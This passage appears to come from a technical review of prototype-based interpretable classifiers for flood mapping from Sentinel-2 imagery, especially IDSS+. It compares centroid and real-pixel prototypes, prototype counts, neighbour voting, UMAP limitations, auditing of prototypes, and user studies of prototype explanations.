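Wang and colleagues do not report the accuracy if the centroids are replaced with real images after epoch 100, with no further training. That score would separate the accuracy lost by using real images from the accuracy gained in the last ten epochs. It would also be more relevant to IDSS+, which chooses its prototypes after the U-Net is trained. A flood mapper could follow DNC by anchoring its prototypes to real pixels and then training the U-Net a little longer, but DNC's segmentation tests used only centroids.

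### Why training on the task makes the choice matter less

The CUB results show the effect of finetuning most directly, because Angelov and colleagues scored the same three networks before and after it. The gap between real images and centroids closed mainly because finetuning raised the scores of real images, by 6.8 points with VGG-16, 7.4 with ResNet-50 and 4.2 with ViT. Centroid scores changed much less, by 2.0, −0.7 and 2.2 points.

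This test was small, with five bird species and 15 prototypes, and its scores varied by up to three points between runs. The losses of 7.90 and 7.46 points with frozen VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are much larger than that variation. All three differences after finetuning are within it, including the apparent advantage of real images with ResNet-50.

In the 2025 revision of their paper, Angelov and colleagues explain that finetuning separates the classes clearly and keeps the members of each class close together. An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose each pixel has one latent number and each class has one prototype, so the boundary between the two classes lies halfway between their prototypes.

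| | Water pixels | Land pixels | Boundary with means | Boundary with nearest real pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0, 1, 5 | 7, 8, 12 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Finetuned | 1.5, 1.75, 2.75 | 8.5, 8.75, 9.75 | 5.5 | 5.25 |

The means are 2 and 9 in both rows, but finetuning has shrunk each class to a quarter of its former width. In the frozen space, the real pixels nearest to the means are 1 and 8. Using them as prototypes moves the boundary from 5.5 to 4.5, so the water pixel at 5 is labeled as land. In the finetuned space, the boundary moves by only 0.25 and no labels change. Any other pair of real pixels, one per class, would also label all six pixels correctly, since the boundary would always fall between 5 and 6.25.

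If this explanation is right, even training images picked at random should make good prototypes once a network has been finetuned. Angelov and colleagues tested random images on the two CIFAR collections:

| Network and data | Prototypes | Frozen: random images (%) | Frozen: centroids (%) | Finetuned: random images (%) | Finetuned: centroids (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.23 | 95.59 | 98.56 | 98.53 |
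| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 72.39 | 79.12 | 89.90 | 90.48 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 120 | 65.55 | 84.12 | 94.92 | 94.91 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 120 | 50.13 | 74.48 | 87.48 | 92.24 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 1,200 | 26.16 | 51.99 | 53.83 | 73.83 |

The ViT and ResNet-50 results fit the explanation well. On CIFAR-10, random selection lowered accuracy by 18.6 points with ResNet-50 and 2.4 points with ViT before finetuning, but by nothing afterward. A real image near a centroid should usually do at least as well as a random one, so using real prototypes with these finetuned models would probably reduce accuracy very little, if at all.

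VGG-16 is a clear exception to Angelov and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of prototypes makes no significant difference after finetuning. With a finetuned VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, random images scored 20 points below centroids. Even with 10,000 prototypes, the gap was 9.6 points. The finetuned network reached 75.08% with its ordinary last layer, so it could separate many of the classes. A network can separate classes even if the latent vectors within each class are widely scattered, because differences in many directions don't affect the last layer's output.

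Training a network on the target task therefore doesn't guarantee compact classes. The U-Net in IDSS+ was trained on WorldFloods with an ordinary last layer, as VGG-16 was on the CIFAR images. The tiny loss of accuracy in IDSS+ suggests that its classes are compact enough, but a version with random pixels would be an easy way to check. If 100 random pixels per class scored nearly as well as 100 centroids, the choice of prototypes would hardly matter for accuracy, and the team could choose the pixels most useful to a human reader.

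### Letting several real examples vote

Most of the losses in IDEAL come from tests in which the single nearest prototype decided the label. One badly placed real image can then cause a mistake on its own. Angelov and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test on a frozen ViT with real prototypes and let several neighbours vote:

| Prototypes that decide the label | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 real image | 94.04 |
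| 3 real images | 94.91 |
| 5 real images | 95.22 |
| 7 real images | 95.32 |
| 9 real images | 95.34 |
| 15 real images | 95.30 |
| 1 centroid | 95.59 |

Nine votes recovered 1.30 of the 1.55 points of accuracy that real images had lost, or 84%. Three votes recovered more than half. Real prototypes lie off-centre in different directions, so their errors partly cancel when several vote.

The benefit levels off because the neighbours often make the same mistake. One real image alone was wrong 5.96% of the time. If three neighbours each had that error rate and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong only about 1% of the time. It was actually wrong 5.09% of the time, so when the nearest prototype was wrong, the next two usually were too.

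On the same network, random training images scored 93.23% with one neighbour, and the images nearest to the centroids scored 94.04%. Choosing images this way closed about a third of the accuracy gap between random images and centroids, and voting then closed most of the rest.

Angelov and colleagues do not report the accuracy of centroids when several of them vote. If voting also helped centroids, the remaining gap would be larger than the 0.25 points in this table. The IDSS+ comparison is fairer in this respect because ten prototypes vote in both versions. Voting may be another reason its real pixels lost so little accuracy.

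### What a frozen extractor could do to a flood mapper

The small loss of accuracy in IDSS+ depends on a U-Net trained on thousands of labelled flood patches. A team without such labels might instead use a frozen network pretrained on general satellite images, but nobody has published how much using real pixels reduces accuracy in that setting.

EuroSAT is the closest substitute because it also consists of Sentinel-2 images, and it had the largest loss of the six ViT-L tests, at 4.96 points. The network had learned mainly from ordinary photographs, which may explain why it organised satellite scenes poorly. With centroids, ViT-L scored 88.93% and the smaller ViT scored 91.30%, although ViT-L did better on the other five collections where Angelov and colleagues tested both networks.

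The frozen vectors contained enough information to distinguish the scenes. Training only a new last layer on the smaller frozen ViT gave 95.17% accuracy on EuroSAT, almost four points above centroids. Such a layer can give more weight to the latent numbers that separate the classes, whereas straight-line distance weights them all equally. Training a small layer to rescale the latent numbers before choosing prototypes might therefore reduce the accuracy lost by using real examples, without finetuning the whole network.

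The accuracy loss on EuroSAT is only a rough guide to the loss in flood mapping, because EuroSAT has one label per scene and more classes than land, water and cloud, and the test used a single neighbour. A vote among ten real pixels would probably lose less. But freezing the extractor would remove the main protection that finetuning gives against badly placed prototypes, so the 0.02 points in the IDSS+ table are not a safe estimate of the loss with a frozen extractor.

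### Other evidence from pixel-wise classifiers

ProtoSeg, which replaces learned prototypes with real training patches, provides the closest thing to a second test on pixels. On Pascal VOC, Sacha and colleagues measured an mIoU of 68.24% with the learned prototypes and 72.00% with the real patches. On Cityscapes, mIoU was 65.38% before the replacement and 67.23% in the finished model.

Much of the gain probably comes from adjusting the weights that turn similarities into class scores, so these increases do not show that real patches are better. The procedure keeps those weights fixed at simple starting values during the main training and adjusts them only after projection. A proper comparison would use learned prototypes with adjusted weights, which the paper does not include. Even that would not settle the question for centroids, because the learned prototypes are not cluster averages.

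The finished ProtoSeg still scored below DeepLabv2, the ordinary network it is based on. On the validation images, DeepLabv2 reached 77.69% on Pascal VOC and 71.40% on Cityscapes, compared with 72.05% and 67.23% for ProtoSeg. These gaps of 5.6 and 4.2 points reflect the whole design as well as different pretraining. Porta and colleagues list projection onto real samples among the reasons that interpretability lowers accuracy in ScaleProtoSeg, along with an extra training goal for diversity and the grouping of prototypes, but they do not measure how much of the loss is due to projection.

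Among these pixel-wise classifiers, only IDSS+ has accuracy scores for both clustered averages and real pixels. Zhang and colleagues match the prototypes in CenterSeg, the 2025 classifier for satellite and aerial images, to patches of training images to show what each prototype represents. But their accuracy tables have no separate row for a version that classifies with the matched patches.

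## How many prototypes to keep, and what the number does to class separation

Both centroids and real pixels require a choice of how many prototypes to store. With too few, some forms of a class may have no prototype. A large set takes longer to search and gives a user more to check. Zhang and colleagues tried seven different numbers of prototypes in IDSS+, using k-means each time.

| Prototypes per class | mIoU (%) | Cloud IoU (%) | Land IoU (%) | Water IoU (%) |
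|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67.15 | 60.59 | 69.06 | 71.80 |
| 20 | 81.44 | 88.05 | 83.03 | 73.23 |
| 50 | 80.91 | 86.61 | 82.08 | 74.03 |
| 100 | 81.90 | 88.46 | 82.72 | 74.52 |
| 1,000 | 81.26 | 88.01 | 81.78 | 74.00 |
| 2,000 | 80.86 | 88.21 | 82.71 | 71.67 |
| 3,000 | 80.37 | 88.00 | 82.34 | 70.77 |

Increasing the number of prototypes from 10 to 20 raised mIoU by 14.3 points. The six scores for 20 to 3,000 prototypes were all within 1.6 points of each other, and 50 prototypes did worse than 20 or 100. The table has only one score for each number of prototypes, so some of these small differences may be due to chance.

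The jump between 10 and 20 prototypes came mostly from cloud, which gained 27.5 points. Land gained 14.0 and water only 1.4. The version with 10 prototypes must therefore have confused land with cloud, because confusing either with water on that scale would have lowered the water score too.

The scores best fit a model that mislabels land as cloud. Of every 100 test pixels, about 59 are land and 16 are cloud. Labelling eight more land pixels as cloud would lower cloud IoU from 88% to about 61% and land IoU from 83% to about 70%. If the model had instead labelled cloud as land, the same fall in cloud IoU would have left land IoU at about 77%.

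### Two plots of the same latent space

Zhang and colleagues drew UMAP plots of the prototypes with 10 and with 100 per class. They observe that the classes separate better with 100 and say this explains the higher score.

Adding prototypes can't move water pixels away from land pixels in the latent space. The U-Net finished training before the clustering began, so each pixel's latent vector is the same however many prototypes the system stores. Extra prototypes only sample the space more densely. The U-Net's last layer reaches an mIoU of 81.71% from these latent vectors, so the classes were already separable when IDSS+ scored 67.15%. Finetuning can move water and land pixels further apart because it changes the latent vectors.

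The plots also omit the most informative setting, 20 prototypes per class. IDSS+ gained 14.75 points between 10 and 100 prototypes per class, and 14.29 of those points came between 10 and 20. If better separation were the cause, a plot with 20 per class should look almost as good as the plot with 100.

### What UMAP keeps and what it distorts

UMAP draws a plot in three steps:

1. Find each point's nearest neighbours in the full space. The standard software uses 15 unless the user changes the setting.
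2. Give each neighbour a weight of exp(−(d − ρ)/σ), where d is its distance and ρ is the distance to the closest neighbour. The scale σ differs from point to point, so that every point's weights add up to the same total.
3. Arrange the points in two dimensions so that strongly linked points lie close together and unlinked points lie apart.

Step 2 discards the scale of the distances. Suppose one prototype has neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and another has them at 1, 2 and 3. For the second prototype, ρ and σ are both ten times larger, so the weights are identical. A tight group and a loose one can therefore look equally compact in the plot, and the width of a gap between two groups does not reliably show the real distance between them.

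Step 3 must also distort distances. In a plane, at most three points can all be equally far from one another, but in 64 dimensions 65 points can. Any flat drawing of those 65 points must place some pairs closer together than others.

The number of prototypes can also affect how separate the classes look in the plot. With ten prototypes per class, each has only nine others of its own class. If UMAP uses 15 neighbours per point, at least six must come from other classes, and those links pull the classes together. With 100 per class, all the neighbours can come from the same class. The better separation in the second plot could therefore be partly due to UMAP itself. The effect may be small, because UMAP gives distant neighbours less weight. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many neighbours they used.

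### Measuring separation in all 64 dimensions

Two common measures avoid the drawing altogether. The silhouette compares a pixel's average distance a to the other pixels of its class with its average distance b to the pixels of the nearest other class:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A water pixel with an average distance of 0.3 to other water and 0.9 to land has a silhouette of (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or 0.67. Values near 1 mean good separation, and a negative value means the pixel is closer on average to another class.

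The silhouette can be misleading when a class has several distinct forms. If clear lakes and brown floodwater lie far apart in the latent space, a brown pixel might have an average distance of 0.8 to all water and 0.7 to land. Its silhouette would be −0.13, even if all its closest neighbours were brown water.

Neighbour purity handles this case better. It is the share of a pixel's nearest neighbours with the same label, which also decides the vote in IDSS+. The neighbours should come from other images, because adjacent pixels in one image often have nearly identical latent vectors and would make the purity look too high.

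Both measures should be computed on pixels rather than prototypes, so that the result is the same whether the system stores 10 prototypes or 3,000, as it should be for a measure of the latent space. With ten prototypes per class and ten neighbours, purity computed on prototypes could never exceed 90%, even with perfectly separated classes, because each prototype has only nine others in its class. Zhang and colleagues report neither measure.

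The number of prototypes, K, affects how far a pixel is from the nearest prototype of its own class. When K is large, this distance shrinks roughly as K^(−1/d), where d is the number of independent directions in which the latent vectors vary. If d is 10, doubling K shortens the distance by only about 7%. This slow improvement is consistent with the flat scores above 20 prototypes but not with the jump between 10 and 20.

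### Ten votes from ten prototypes

The neighbour vote may explain the jump, although nobody has tested this. Zhang and colleagues set the number of voting neighbours at ten and mention no other value for the experiment. With ten prototypes per class, ten neighbours are a third of all the stored prototypes, so the vote includes some that barely resemble the pixel.

Suppose the system stores ten prototypes per class. Four of the water prototypes represent brown water and six represent clear lakes, while six of the land prototypes represent wet soil. A new pixel of brown water is about 0.1 from the brown-water prototypes, about 0.4 from the wet-soil ones and about 0.6 from the clear-lake ones. If the ten nearest prototypes vote, land wins six to four, even though the four closest are all water.

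If the system stored twice as many prototypes in the same proportions, eight would represent brown water:

| Prototypes per class | Water votes | Land votes | Label from ten neighbours | Label from one neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | Land | Water |
| 20 | 8 | 2 | Water | Water |

A group of similar prototypes is guaranteed a majority only if it has at least six members. Six prototypes make up 60% of a class with ten prototypes, 30% of a class with 20 and 6% of a class with 100. Many real forms of land, water and cloud could make up less than 60% of their class but more than 30%.

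The vote could also explain the confusion between land and cloud. Prototypes that lie close together enter the vote together, while those of a varied class are spread over several forms. If cloud prototypes are more tightly grouped than land prototypes, a land pixel may have four land prototypes nearest to it and six cloud prototypes just beyond them, and so be classified as cloud by six votes to four.

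The same shortage would affect the confidence map in IDSS+. Zhang and colleagues count a decision as highly confident when more than eight of the pixel's ten nearest prototypes belong to the same class. With only ten prototypes per class, at least nine of a class's ten would have to be among those nearest. Even a typical lake pixel might fall short if some of the water prototypes represented muddy rivers.

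A rerun with one voting neighbour would show whether the vote or a lack of coverage caused the score of about 67% with ten prototypes per class. If the score rose to about 81%, the vote was the cause. If it stayed near 67%, ten prototypes were too few to represent the classes. The test needs no new training or clustering.

### Systems in which one prototype decides

Three other segmentation methods give each pixel the class of its single nearest prototype. Wang and colleagues varied the number of prototypes in DNC, Zhou and colleagues did so with a network called SegFormer, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues did so in CenterSeg.

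| Method and data | Prototypes per class | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DNC, ADE20K | 1, 5, 10, 20 | 43.2, 44.0, 44.3, 44.0 |
| SegFormer with centroids, ADE20K | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 | 45.5, 46.0, 46.4, 46.5, 46.4 |
| CenterSeg, Vaihingen | 1, 4, 8, 16 | 78.64, 83.16, 83.97, 83.35 |

None of the three drops sharply at around ten prototypes. On ADE20K, using one prototype per class lowers the score by only about a point. CenterSeg loses more, and with one prototype it scores below the 82.87% that the same network reaches with an ordinary last layer. Buildings and vegetation vary widely in aerial images, which may be why a single average represents them poorly.

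Each curve levels off or dips slightly at the end. Wang and colleagues suggest that too many clusters pick out insignificant patterns, which may harm the decision. Zhang, Ma and colleagues propose that a dataset has a fixed number of significant patterns, so prototypes beyond that number add little.

These results only weakly support the voting explanation, because all three methods use their prototypes during training. A network trained with one prototype per class can learn to gather the whole class around it. The U-Net in IDSS+ was trained without prototypes, so it could not learn to do this.

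IDEAL is a closer comparison because it also chooses prototypes after the network is trained. Angelov and colleagues tested it on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with 12 and 500 centroids per class (120 and 5,000 in total), and gave each image the class of its nearest centroid.

| Feature extractor | Frozen: 120 centroids (%) | Frozen: 5,000 centroids (%) | Finetuned: 120 centroids (%) | Finetuned: 5,000 centroids (%) |
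|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.12 | 86.65 | 94.91 | 95.50 |
| ResNet-101 | 90.19 | 91.50 | 95.55 | 95.51 |
| VGG-16 | 74.48 | 75.94 | 92.24 | 92.55 |

Using about 42 times as many centroids improved accuracy by at most 2.5 points, and by at most 0.6 points in the finetuned networks. Twelve centroids per class therefore worked well when only the nearest one determined the predicted class. The U-Net in IDSS+ was also trained on its target task, so ten prototypes per class might have worked there too if fewer neighbours had voted. However, CIFAR-10 has one label per photograph, and a class such as land may need more prototypes than a class such as ship.

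How a method chooses its prototypes can matter more than how many it keeps. On all three frozen networks, 120 centroids beat 5,000 training images picked at random. With ResNet-50, random images scored 65.55% with 120 prototypes and 80.40% with 5,000. On a frozen ViT, xDNN scored 93.59% with 112 prototypes, while ELM, a clustering method in which the user sets a radius instead of the number of prototypes, scored 90.61% with 6,685. A flood mapper that uses carelessly chosen real pixels might therefore need far more prototypes than one that uses centroids.

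### Evidence that few prototypes can be too few

A medical study gives a reason to doubt that the vote explains everything. In *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) classified images from a swallowed capsule camera as normal or abnormal. They used a frozen vision transformer trained on endoscopy images to produce latent vectors for small image patches, then clustered the vectors within each class. One of their classifiers labelled each patch by a vote among its nearest prototypes, and they chose the best number of prototypes in the vote separately for each total number of prototypes.

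They scored the results by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Prototypes per class | AUC of the neighbour vote |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.645 |
| 7 | 0.757 |
| 9 | 0.816 |
| 11 | 0.823 |
| 13 | 0.811 |
| 15 | 0.823 |

The classifier did badly with five prototypes per class, even though the size of the vote suited the number of prototypes. The more likely cause is that five prototypes were too few to cover the abnormal class, which combined inflammation, damaged blood vessels and polyps. By nine prototypes per class, most of the loss in performance had disappeared.

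The data were also harder to separate than flood pixels. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis gave every patch the label of its whole image, so healthy tissue in an abnormal image counted as abnormal. Their network was frozen, whereas the U-Net in IDSS+ had trained on pixel labels for the same three classes. The study shows that coverage can cause a steep fall, but in IDSS+ coverage and the vote may both have contributed.

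### Why thousands of prototypes may harm water

At the other end of the range, water IoU fell from 74.52% with 100 prototypes per class to 70.77% with 3,000. Land and cloud IoU each fell by less than half a point. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Wrong labels are one possible cause. A group of similar pixels gets prototypes roughly in proportion to its share of the class. To get the six prototypes that guarantee a majority, a group needs about 6% of the class's pixels when the class has 100 prototypes, but only 0.2% when it has 3,000. A small set of wet fields that an analyst mislabeled as water could then have enough prototypes to make the classifier label similar fields as water on new maps.

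Water is the class most exposed to this problem. It has one-sixteenth as many training pixels as land, so the same number of mislabelled pixels makes up a share sixteen times as large. Many of the known label errors also lie along the edges of water.

Recall and false alarms for each number of prototypes would help to test this idea, but the paper reports only IoU. If mislabelled land is the cause, false alarms should rise with the number of prototypes while recall stays about the same. Letting more neighbours vote should also recover some of the lost IoU. With 100 prototypes per class, ten neighbours are one in 30 of all prototypes, and the same proportion of 9,000 would be 300 neighbours.

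Large sets also take longer to search. A simple search of one 256 by 256 patch takes about 590 million distance calculations with 3,000 prototypes per class, 20 million with 100, and 4 million with 20. For a small satellite with limited power, that is a good reason to prefer the smaller sets even if accuracy were equal.

### A number chosen on the test maps

The scores for 100 prototypes are identical to the main IDSS+ result for all three classes and mIoU. Zhang and colleagues write that they set 100 prototypes and ten neighbours "after multiple tests to give the best results". They apparently chose the number of prototypes using the same 11 test maps on which they report accuracy, although WorldFloods has six validation maps for such choices.

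The best of several scores is usually a little too high, because luck helps decide which one is highest. Suppose the six prototype counts from 20 upwards were equally good, and their scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest of the six would then overstate the true accuracy by about 0.4 points on average. At its best prototype count, IDSS+ beat the U-Net's mIoU by only 0.19 points, and at every other count in the table it scored below the U-Net.

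The advantage on water is more secure, because IDSS+ beat the U-Net's water IoU of 72.95% with 20, 50, 100 and 1,000 prototypes per class. The size of the lead is still uncertain, since 100 prototypes per class gave both the highest water score and the highest mIoU. The team also tuned the number of neighbours without reporting the scores for other values, so the number of settings they compared is unknown.

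A fairer procedure would choose the number of prototypes on the validation maps and then score the test maps once. Six validation maps may be too few for a reliable choice, so the team could also rotate through the five test floods, choosing the number on four and scoring the fifth. On the present evidence, 20 prototypes per class would be reasonable for a system that people have to inspect. That setting scored 0.46 points below the best mIoU, and people would have 60 prototypes to review instead of 300.

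## What a person can check with each kind of prototype

Reviewing every prototype is more practical when there are fewer of them, but what a reviewer can find depends on the display. Some systems display the prototype used in the vote, and others display a stand-in for it.

### What the user sees and what decides the label

IDSS shows the user the mean band values of a cluster and classifies pixels using the mean of that cluster's latent vectors.

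Other systems decide with a centroid and display a real example. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, introduced KMEx, which converts a trained image classifier into a system of this type:

1. Run k-means on the latent vectors of each class's training images.
2. Replace the classifier's last layer with a rule that gives a new image the class of its nearest centroid.
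3. Show the user the training images closest to that centroid.

Gautam and colleagues call the displayed images an approximation. They consider it justified because k-means is unlikely to put a centroid far from the training data. Even a small gap can matter, however, when a new case lies near the border between two classes. In this invented example, each pixel has one latent number, and the new pixel is at 5.2:

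| Class | Cluster members | Centroid | Pixel on display | Distance to centroid | Distance to pixel on display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1, 2, 6 | 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Land | 7, 8, 9 | 8 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The water centroid is closer, so the system labels the new pixel as water and displays the water pixel at 2 as the reason. But the new pixel is closer to the land pixel at 8 than to the water pixel at 2. If the system compared the new pixel with these two pixels instead of the centroids, it would label it as land.

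The IDEAL results show that centroids and the real training images nearest to them can often support different answers. On EuroSAT, replacing each centroid with its nearest training image lowered accuracy by 4.96 percentage points, so the predicted class must have changed for at least 4.96% of the test images.

IDSS+ with k-medoids avoids the conflict because the pixel it displays is also the one used in the classification vote. Nobody can interpret that pixel's latent vector, which also depends on the pixel's surroundings, but an auditor can verify it by running the source patch through the U-Net again, which should reproduce the stored vector. If it doesn't, someone has changed the network or the record. Verifying a centroid this way would require the vectors of every pixel in the cluster.

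### PCX and flood images from drones

Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) also pairs averages with real examples, but its averages don't decide anything. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, designed it to check a finished network, which continues to make its own predictions. PCX works as follows:

1. For each training prediction, estimate how much each of the network's internal features contributed.
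2. For each class, fit a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to these lists of contributions. The mean of each distribution is a prototype.
3. Match a new prediction to the most likely prototype, and report which features contributed unusually much or little.

The cluster mean may not match any training image, so Dreyer and colleagues show the closest one "for illustration purposes". A cluster can still reveal a labeling mistake that many training images share. In ImageNet, for example, the prototypes exposed tigers labeled "tiger cat" and buses labeled "passenger car".

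*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) applied PCX to a network that outlines floods in drone images. Several of the ten prototypes represented long, narrow floods, one represented a flooded plain and another represented street flooding. Each list of contributions describes a whole predicted flood area, so this version of PCX can't explain the label of a single pixel.

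The same team found a case where comparing a prediction with a prototype exposed an error. A second network, which detects cars, mistook a roof window for a white car. PCX flagged the prediction as unusual because a feature that responds to the side windows of white vehicles had contributed more than normal. This is a single example, and Heydari and colleagues don't report how often PCX catches such errors or raises false alarms.

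A flood mapper that uses centroids could allow a similar comparison by showing how far the new pixel is from the cluster average in each band. If a water cluster has a mean near-infrared reflectance of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.01, a new pixel at 0.09 is five standard deviations above the cluster mean. A single real pixel has no spread, so the user can't tell from it alone whether a difference of 0.05 is unusual.

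*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of comparison into an image model. The model assigns each image patch to one shared prototype and separately records how the patch differs from it. A person can therefore examine a bird's beak and how it differs from a typical beak as two separate items.

### An audit of one flood pixel

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an expert could use a match like the one between north-west and south-east Britain to relate the current flood to earlier ones. The details below are invented to show how an audit might proceed.

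| | New pixel | Closest prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Riverside field, north-west | Riverside field, south-east |
| Month | February | January |
| Green reflectance | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Near-infrared reflectance | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Short-wave infrared reflectance (band 11) | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| NDWI | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| Label | Water, from the classifier | Water, from a flood map |

The auditor could take these steps:

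1. Compare the band values. The two pixels are much alike, but both are bright for water in the infrared bands, and both fall below even the tuned NDWI threshold of −0.22.
2. Compare the places and dates. Both images show riverside fields in winter, so differences in season or land use don't explain the brightness.
3. Open the prototype's source image. The pixel lies in a bare, brown field, and the only visible water is in the river.
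4. Trace the label. An analyst drew the flood outline from a radar image taken three days before the Sentinel-2 image, and the field had drained in between.
5. Relabel the prototype as land, or delete it, and repeat the vote.

If water had won by six votes to four, relabelling this prototype would produce a tie. Deleting it would give its vote to the eleventh-nearest prototype. The auditor would then check the other water prototypes, since several of them may have wrong labels from the same outdated flood outline.

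Steps 3 and 4 matter most because WorldFloods contains many pairs of images from different days. The band values alone raised a suspicion, but the source image and the label's history confirmed it.

### What a centroid allows instead

Now suppose that IDSS had stored the average of the prototype's cluster, and that half the cluster's members were drained fields and half were real water:

| | Drained fields | Real water | Centroid |
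|---|---|---|---|
| Green reflectance | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Near-infrared reflectance | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Short-wave infrared reflectance (band 11) | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| NDWI | −0.31 | 0.50 | −0.09 |

The centroid's NDWI is above −0.22, so the tuned threshold would classify it as water. An analyst might take it for muddy or shallow water and accept it. Because the centroid is an average, it has no source image to open, date to compare or single label to trace.

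The analyst can still compare a centroid's average bands with known water spectra, count its members and see how much they vary. In this cluster, a large spread in the near infrared would be a clear warning.

Defenders of centroids reply that the analyst can also look at the training pixels in the cluster. Schlinge and colleagues describe related work on image classifiers that uses several training examples to show what one prototype represents. IDSS would need one more pass through the training pixels to assign each to its final centroid. It could then keep a random sample of perhaps 20 pixels per cluster, with their locations and dates.

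Checking several members of a cluster can reveal more than checking only its medoid. If 10% of the members have wrong labels, one random member has a 10% chance of being mislabeled, and a random sample of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one error. In the invented cluster, the medoid could easily have been a pixel of real water, and the auditor would have found nothing wrong.

Showing a cluster's members is useful, but it isn't a reason to prefer centroids, because a medoid has a cluster too. A system can base its decision on medoids, which are real training pixels, and also show a sample of the pixels each one represents. The user can then check both the evidence behind the decision and how typical it is.

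### One correct pixel and one wrong one

Zhang and colleagues illustrate two decisions with UMAP plots. One shows the water pixel that IDSS+ mislabelled as land, and the other shows a correctly labelled water pixel that lies near the water prototypes.

The land prototypes for the apparently misclassified pixel might be real land, in which case the U-Net has confused this kind of water with land and needs better training. They might instead be water pixels mislabeled as land, in which case correcting the labels would be enough. The reference map might also be wrong, and the pixel might really be land.

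An auditor with real prototypes could tell these cases apart by opening the source images of the prototypes and the new pixel. With centroids, the auditor would have to open samples from up to ten clusters. Zhang and colleagues give no band values, locations or vote counts for either pixel, so a reader can't do this check.

### When ten votes agree on the wrong label

In the confidence map, Zhang and colleagues use dark colours for pixels where the winning class has more than 80% of the ten votes, and lighter colours for the rest. Users can change this threshold.

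| Votes for water, land and cloud | Label | Share of votes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | Water | 1.0 | High |
| 1, 9, 0 | Land | 0.9 | High |
| 8, 2, 0 | Water | 0.8 | Low |
| 4, 3, 3 | Water | 0.4 | Low |

The map is useful for finding pixels where the prototypes disagree, such as those along a shoreline or at the edge of a cloud. But the prototypes can also agree on a wrong label. If the U-Net places a water pixel deep among land prototypes, all ten may vote for land, and the map will show full confidence in that label. The mislabelled pixel in the UMAP plot may be such a case.

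The share of votes also does not reflect how similar the prototypes are to the new pixel. Ten land prototypes with a similarity of 0.98 produce the same confidence as ten with a similarity of 0.30. Showing the nearest prototype's similarity next to the vote would reveal the difference.

A vote share of 0.9 doesn't mean the label has a 90% chance of being right. To find that chance, a researcher would group the test pixels by their number of agreeing votes and count the correct labels in each group. Zhang and colleagues don't report this test. Until someone runs it, a reviewer should check a sample of the high-confidence pixels as well as the doubtful ones.

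### Studies with participants

All these checks work only if people can use prototypes to find mistakes. None of the studies described here tested this with single-pixel prototypes, and Zhang and colleagues report no user study. The closest evidence comes from prototypes that are patches of photographs.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study, with 950 people recruited for 19 tests of four explanation methods. Two of the methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, use prototypes. ProtoTree follows a series of branches, each chosen by whether a prototype appears in the image. Participants looked at bird photographs without species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

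In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to identify the correct species.

| Result | ProtoPNet (%) | ProtoTree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that participants believed | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Wrong predictions that participants believed | 53.6 | 62.8 |
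| Right choice among four (guessing gives 25%) | 54.5 | 33.8 |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Their similarity ratings also differed from the models' scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the two was only 0.06.

Even so, people would on average switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones. They might therefore give up accuracy for explanations that don't help them catch errors.

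In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticised this design, arguing that people use fine-grained rating scales inconsistently and that the tests hid the similarity scores the models use. In their own tests of seven methods, participants compared pairs of images and could also answer "both" or "none".

Participants still found the prototype similar to the matching part of the new image in only 43.0% of cases for TesNet, the best method, and 40.4% for ProtoPNet. But they correctly predicted ProtoPNet's answer 96.0% of the time when they saw its ten strongest prototypes with their class numbers and relative scores.

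Users of IDSS+ would probably find the vote just as easy to follow, since they only have to count ten labels. The ten prototypes also determine the label completely, whereas in ProtoPool the ten strongest prototypes alone gave the same answer as the full model for only 12% of images. But users can't tell from the vote count whether the prototypes resemble the new pixel or whether the label is right.

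Another difficulty is that people can guess a class from a set of prototypes even when many of the individual prototypes don't help. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann et al., 2023) reports a smaller study in which 15 people tried to identify everyday objects from prototypes, with ten classes to choose from. The participants were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree, but all of them found a prototype useful in only 27% of cases for ProtoPNet and 20% for ProtoTree.

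Studies since 2025 give a slightly better picture but leave the main problem in place:

- In *EPIC* (2025), participants were confident about a model's correct predictions but had difficulty identifying the wrong ones.
- Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues (2026), in *PiPS*, tested real training patches as explanations for a segmentation network. On a scale from 1 to 5, 26 participants gave the patches an average of 3.15 for similarity to the new image and 3.60 for showing a feature that was visible in it. Nobody had to find an error.
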